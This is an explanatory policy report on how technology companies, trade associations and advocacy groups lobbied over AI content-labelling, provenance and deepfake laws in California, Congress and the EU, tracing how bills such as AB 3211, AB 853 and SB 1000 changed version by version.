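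A voluntary scheme also lets a company improve the part that regulators look at. In Japan, Meta staff identified the searches that people used to find scam advertisements in its public library, ran them repeatedly and deleted what they found. One document described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the deletions also removed the scams from Meta's platforms. Both accounts can be true. If a platform can predict which files a regulator will use to test its AI labels, the regulator should expect it to concentrate on labelling those files.

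## How lobbying has shaped the bills

Meta's playbook on advertiser verification was leaked. No comparable documents have emerged about the American bills on AI content, so the evidence of lobbying comes mostly from successive versions of the bills, committee analyses and letters. These records show what a group asked for and how a bill changed, but they rarely show that the group caused the change unless a legislator or committee gives the reason.

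### The bot law of 2018

An early version of California's Senate Bill 1001 would have required large platforms to let users report undisclosed bots (accounts that post automatically), and to investigate and act on the reports. The enacted law instead forbids people to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It states that it imposes no duty on the companies that run online platforms.

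The digital-rights group EFF campaigned against the reporting system. It expected platforms to act on bad reports, as they do with copyright notices, and feared that people wrongly accused of being bots would have to give up their anonymity to prove otherwise. When lawmakers removed the platform duties, EFF called it a victory and credited itself and its allies. Its own account is weak evidence that the campaign caused the change, especially since the platforms had an interest in the same outcome. The law has been hard to enforce because usually only the platform can tell who runs a bot.

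### AB 3211 and the label for unknown origin

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. The 10 June text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), went much further than anything California later enacted. Platforms with at least 1 million Californian users would have had to:

- label content as fully synthetic, partly synthetic or not synthetic, and let users open the details;
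- use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find AI content that had lost its watermark or never had one;
- ask uploaders about content without readable provenance data;
- label content as being of "unknown provenance" if they could not detect its origin;
- store fingerprints of deceptive unmarked content in a database shared with other platforms and the state.

Independent auditors would have checked an annual risk report. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. For Meta, 5% of 2024 revenue would have been about $8.2 billion.

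AB 3211's label for unknown origin addressed a problem that AB 853 leaves open. If a hoaxer had stripped the record from the fake clip of the mayor, the clip would still have carried a warning under AB 3211. But almost every genuine phone video would have carried the same warning, and people might soon have stopped noticing it.

CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) reproduces the official summaries of each version, which show the bill weakening steadily during the summer. The penalty for intentional or grossly negligent violations fell to $500,000 and then to $100,000 per violation. The uploader's declaration disappeared from the summary, and a yearly transparency report replaced the audited one. The platform duties were delayed from March 2025 to July 2026, but the label for content of unknown origin remained.

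The later versions also required platforms to name the copyright holder or licensor when they labelled songs and music videos. Record companies stood to gain from this, but it is unclear from the summaries who asked for it.

The industry split around the time of the amendments. Adobe, OpenAI and Microsoft had opposed the bill as "unworkable" and "overly burdensome", but by late August they supported it, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024). The timing suggests that the amendments met their objections. All three companies belong to C2PA, whose standard becomes more valuable if platforms have to display provenance data. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members include large platforms, still opposed the bill on the Senate floor.

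The Senate never voted on the bill. On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Lena Gonzalez moved it to the inactive file. KQED reported that Wicks regretted the Senate's failure to take up what she called "model policy for the rest of the nation". CCIA's *California Capitol Closeout* (2024) said the bill had faced more opposition than SB 942, the law for developers passed in the same session. CCIA attributed this to the bill's breadth and complexity, and did not claim credit for stopping the bill.

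It is therefore plausible that the platforms' associations killed AB 3211, but the record does not prove it. The Senate was also short of time and had a simpler bill on the same subject. Opposition also came from outside the platforms. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, described AB 3211 as in some ways more aggressive than SB 1047, the better-known bill on the risks of very large AI models. It objected that the duties covered every AI developer, with no threshold to protect start-ups.

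The associations had less success with AB 2655, the election deepfake law. The legislature passed it in the same session over objections from industry and civil-liberties groups, and the platforms then defeated it in court.

### AB 853, version by version

Wicks returned to the subject in February 2025 with AB 853, which was at first a placeholder. Its first substantive text, dated 28 March, required platforms to retain any available provenance data and to show users either the data or a notice that it existed.

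Some of the later narrowing came from the legislature's own staff. In April, analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that a duty to retain everything could expose personal information. They suggested limiting it to data about devices and AI systems, and the May text did so. The analysts also suggested giving camera makers more time, as TechNet and CCIA wanted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Wicks agreed to a two-year delay because the technology was still developing. This is good evidence that the feasibility argument worked, though that argument came from more than one source.

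The July text contained that delay but left the platforms' duties as they were in May. The 5 September text changed those duties substantially, and the governor signed that version in October.

| | May and July texts | September text, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Social media, content sharing, all messaging, advertising networks, stand-alone search engines, web browsers | Social media, file sharing, mass messaging, stand-alone search engines |
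| Looking for marks | No express duty | Must detect data that follows widely adopted specifications |
| Notice to users | A conspicuous label for any machine-readable provenance data the platform detects, with the AI system's name and version | An interface that clearly and conspicuously names the AI system or camera |
| Inspection | Any provenance information | Standard-compliant data about the system or device, through a display, a link or a download |
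| Stripping of data | Forbidden outright | Forbidden only if the platform does it knowingly, can technically avoid it, and the data follow a standard |
| Personal provenance data | Platform may not retain it | No such rule |
| Start of platform duties | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses said the September amendments narrowed the bill and removed several platform requirements. TechNet told senators that the same amendments imposed new obligations on large platforms and model-hosting sites.

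The texts mostly support the floor analysis. The amendments removed browsers, advertising networks and ordinary private messaging from the bill. They also weakened the ban on stripping data. Under the July text, a video site whose software discarded the mayor clip's signed record during re-encoding would have broken the law even if the company did not know. Under the September text, a prosecutor must show that the site discarded the record knowingly and could have avoided doing so.

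TechNet was right on two points, however. The May text required platforms to label data that they "detected", but did not require them to look for it. A platform that never checked its uploads could have argued that it had nothing to label. The September text fixed this, which probably did more for enforcement than any other change. It also required platforms to identify camera recordings, whereas the earlier label named only AI systems.

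TechNet was wrong about model-hosting sites. The May text already barred them from offering AI systems that left out the required disclosures. The September text limited the rule to knowing violations by sites that offer code or model weights for download. It also dropped a ban on tools made mainly to remove the disclosures.

The floor analysis does not identify who asked for the September changes. Several match the trade associations' objections that standards were unfinished and that compliance might be infeasible. But the associations did not get an exemption for devices sold to businesses, a clear rule on embedded content, or a rule letting each manufacturer comply with a single product. They also had a fair complaint about procedure, because the Senate passed the bill, 30 to 6, only six days after the amendments. The Assembly approved the changes 60 to 4.

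Consumer Reports, Truepic and advocacy groups such as TechEquity Action supported the bill. Its opponents included California Civil Liberties Advocacy, whose reasons the analyses do not give, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA).

The RIAA's opposition is hard to explain from the public record. The RIAA was not among the opponents listed in the mid-July analysis, but it was on the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' list of 29 August. The provision on downloads that copyright owners later attacked was added to the bill a week after that list. The RIAA may have wanted the copyright notices that AB 3211 would have required, but that is only a guess.

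### Copyright owners and AI developers in 2026

The clearest case of influence came the next year. Under AB 853, a platform could meet its duty to let users inspect provenance data by letting them download a copy of the content with the data attached. According to Wicks, groups representing copyright owners feared that this would make piracy easier. According to the Assembly's analysis of AB 2713, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), that bill changed the option to address their concern. Users may now download the data without the film or song.

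The Motion Picture Association, the RIAA and the Entertainment Union Coalition supported AB 2713, and nobody registered opposition. The Senate passed it 40 to 0, and the Assembly gave final approval 78 to 0. The platforms had little reason to resist, since they could already comply by displaying the data on their own sites.

In March 2026, AB 2713 was briefly a bill to raise the penalty for violating the AI Transparency Act from $5,000 to $5,500. The increase had been removed by 6 April. The bill's history includes no reason for the change, and the removal alone doesn't show that a lobbyist was responsible, because legislators often use a minor bill as a placeholder for a later one.

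SB 1000, which rewrote the AI developers' duties, passed the Senate by 33 to 1 and had no recorded opposition when it reached the Assembly committee in June 2026. TechNet, which had fought AB 853, offered to support SB 1000 if the author amended it. The developers' law was due to begin on 2 August, so defeating SB 1000 would have left TechNet's members with the older version, which was worse for them. The bill also favoured large developers by ending their duty to offer a visible label. Its main new burden fell on smaller developers, because it removed the threshold of 1 million users.

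TechNet welcomed the removal of the visible label because it considered such labels unfeasible. The record does not show whether Senator Becker acted on the industry's arguments or on his own concern about how viewers interpret unlabelled posts.

An earlier version of SB 1000 would have limited an exemption for video games to games that cannot produce highly realistic content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Becker dropped this limit after negotiating with the industry and the committee.

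Disability Rights California, a much smaller lobby, got part of what it wanted. It had asked for an exemption for audio tools that help people speak, but Becker feared that dishonest developers would exploit it and offered only the notice about assistive technology in the hidden mark. Committee staff suggested a delay to let the marking technology adapt. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires the notice from 2029 and forbids developers to claim falsely that a system is assistive.

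### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Snap and X supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which created a removal duty for platforms. Melania Trump campaigned for it, as did teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them. The Senate passed it without opposition in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

The Act required little that these companies had not already promised. Their own rules banned such images, and the largest companies had reporting systems. The Act also protects good-faith removals and gives victims no right to sue, both of which suited the companies. They supported the Act publicly, but that does not show whether they asked for those terms. The victims' stories and the bill's narrow subject would probably have been enough to pass it without the companies' support, since few legislators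 want to vote against removing sexual images of children.

After succeeding in 2018, civil-liberties groups such as CDT failed in 2025 to persuade Congress to add a penalty for false reports or an exception for matters of public concern. In 2018 EFF's aims had matched the platforms' interest in avoiding a duty, but in 2025 the largest platforms were on the other side. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that free-speech objections succeed more easily when wealthy companies share them.

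### The NO FAKES Act and the record companies

Senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. It would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. A platform would avoid liability if it removed an unauthorised copy after a notice and used digital fingerprints to keep matching copies off its service. This is closer to the EU's Article 17 on copyright than to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the platform's work continues after it removes the first copy.

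Record companies, film studios and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA wanted the bill. YouTube, which had opposed Article 17, endorsed it, and so did OpenAI. YouTube presented the bill as a way to protect creators, but the company plausibly had other reasons to support it. YouTube was already extending Content ID to faces and voices, while smaller rivals would have to build or buy a similar system. The bill would also replace many newer state laws on digital replicas with one national rule.

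EFF objected that fingerprint filters would remove parody and commentary, and that the bill would make it too easy to obtain an uploader's identity. The bill exempts news, satire and criticism, but software such as Content ID cannot recognise these uses. The bill, like the AI Labeling Act, will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

None of this would require a platform to label AI content. The music and film companies want control over particular voices, faces and works, so correctly labeling an AI clone of a singer would not satisfy them.

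### Preemption of state laws

Because California has passed more demanding rules than Congress, companies can also gain by persuading Congress to override the states. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban.

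State attorneys general, child-safety groups and allies of the music industry opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about her state's law against cloning musicians' voices, proposed the amendment that removed the ban. The Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 on 1 July.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. CCIA promoted the idea with an estimate that overriding state laws would bring a "$600 billion AI abundance dividend", but Congress left preemption out of the bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California revised its provenance rules in 2026.

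A federal ban on state AI laws could weaken AB 853 even if the ban didn't mention platforms. AB 853's platform duties might survive because they regulate how a website displays information, but its requirement that developers mark AI output clearly regulates AI. If Congress overrode only that requirement, platforms would still have to look for marks that developers no longer had to add.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

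Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, a little more than an hour's revenue, and about $26 million in 2025. Its disclosures list the subjects and bills that its lobbyists discussed but give a single spending total, so nobody can work out how much, if any, went to lobbying on AI labels.

Election spending grew faster. In August 2025 Meta announced a political committee to support California candidates who favoured light regulation of AI, and it later created another for races in other states. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Leading the Future, a separate group that launched with more than $100 million in commitments, drew its money mainly from AI investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, the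 AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

These sums show that the companies care about AI law in general, but not that their spending affected labelling bills. The governor signed AB 853 two months after Meta announced its California committee, and AB 2713 passed the following year with no votes against it. But election money can also discourage legislators from introducing a bill at all, which voting records would not show.

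### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's fight over copyright had powerful companies on both sides. The European Commission's 2016 proposal for what became Article 17 referred to "effective content recognition technologies", meaning filters. Record companies and publishers wanted platforms to pay for music and other works or block them. YouTube urged its creators to protest, and digital-rights groups organised demonstrations against upload filters. Some film and sports companies turned against the compromise text in early 2019 because they thought it protected platforms too much.

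Parliament rejected its first negotiating text in July 2018 and approved the final directive by 348 votes to 274 in March 2019. The final text addressed critics' objections by dropping the reference to recognition technology and adding safeguards for lawful uploads and small new services. But it kept the "best efforts" rule, which in practice means filters, so the critics influenced the wording more than what platforms would have to do.

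The evidence of a company's intentions is better for the Digital Services Act (DSA). In 2020 the French magazine *Le Point* obtained a Google document setting out a 60-day plan to resist the law. The plan included enlisting American officials and weakening support for Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to Breton. The 2022 law kept the safe harbour and the ban on general monitoring, which both platforms and civil-liberties groups wanted. It also imposed the systemic-risk duties on the largest services, so the plan failed to stop the main new rules.

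American officials opposed foreign platform rules more forcefully in 2025. In January, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that were "going after American companies". In February Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign rules and fines aimed at American technology firms. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had told its diplomats to lobby against the DSA. After the Commission fined X in December, the department barred Breton and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation from entering the United States.

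Zuckerberg's request and the government's actions are both on record, but the administration had its own objections to European speech rules and might have acted without him. The pressure did not change the DSA's text in 2025 or prevent the fine against X. It may have made the Commission slower or more cautious in other cases, but that would be much harder to detect than a change to a bill, because the Commission does not publish the decisions it considered and dropped.
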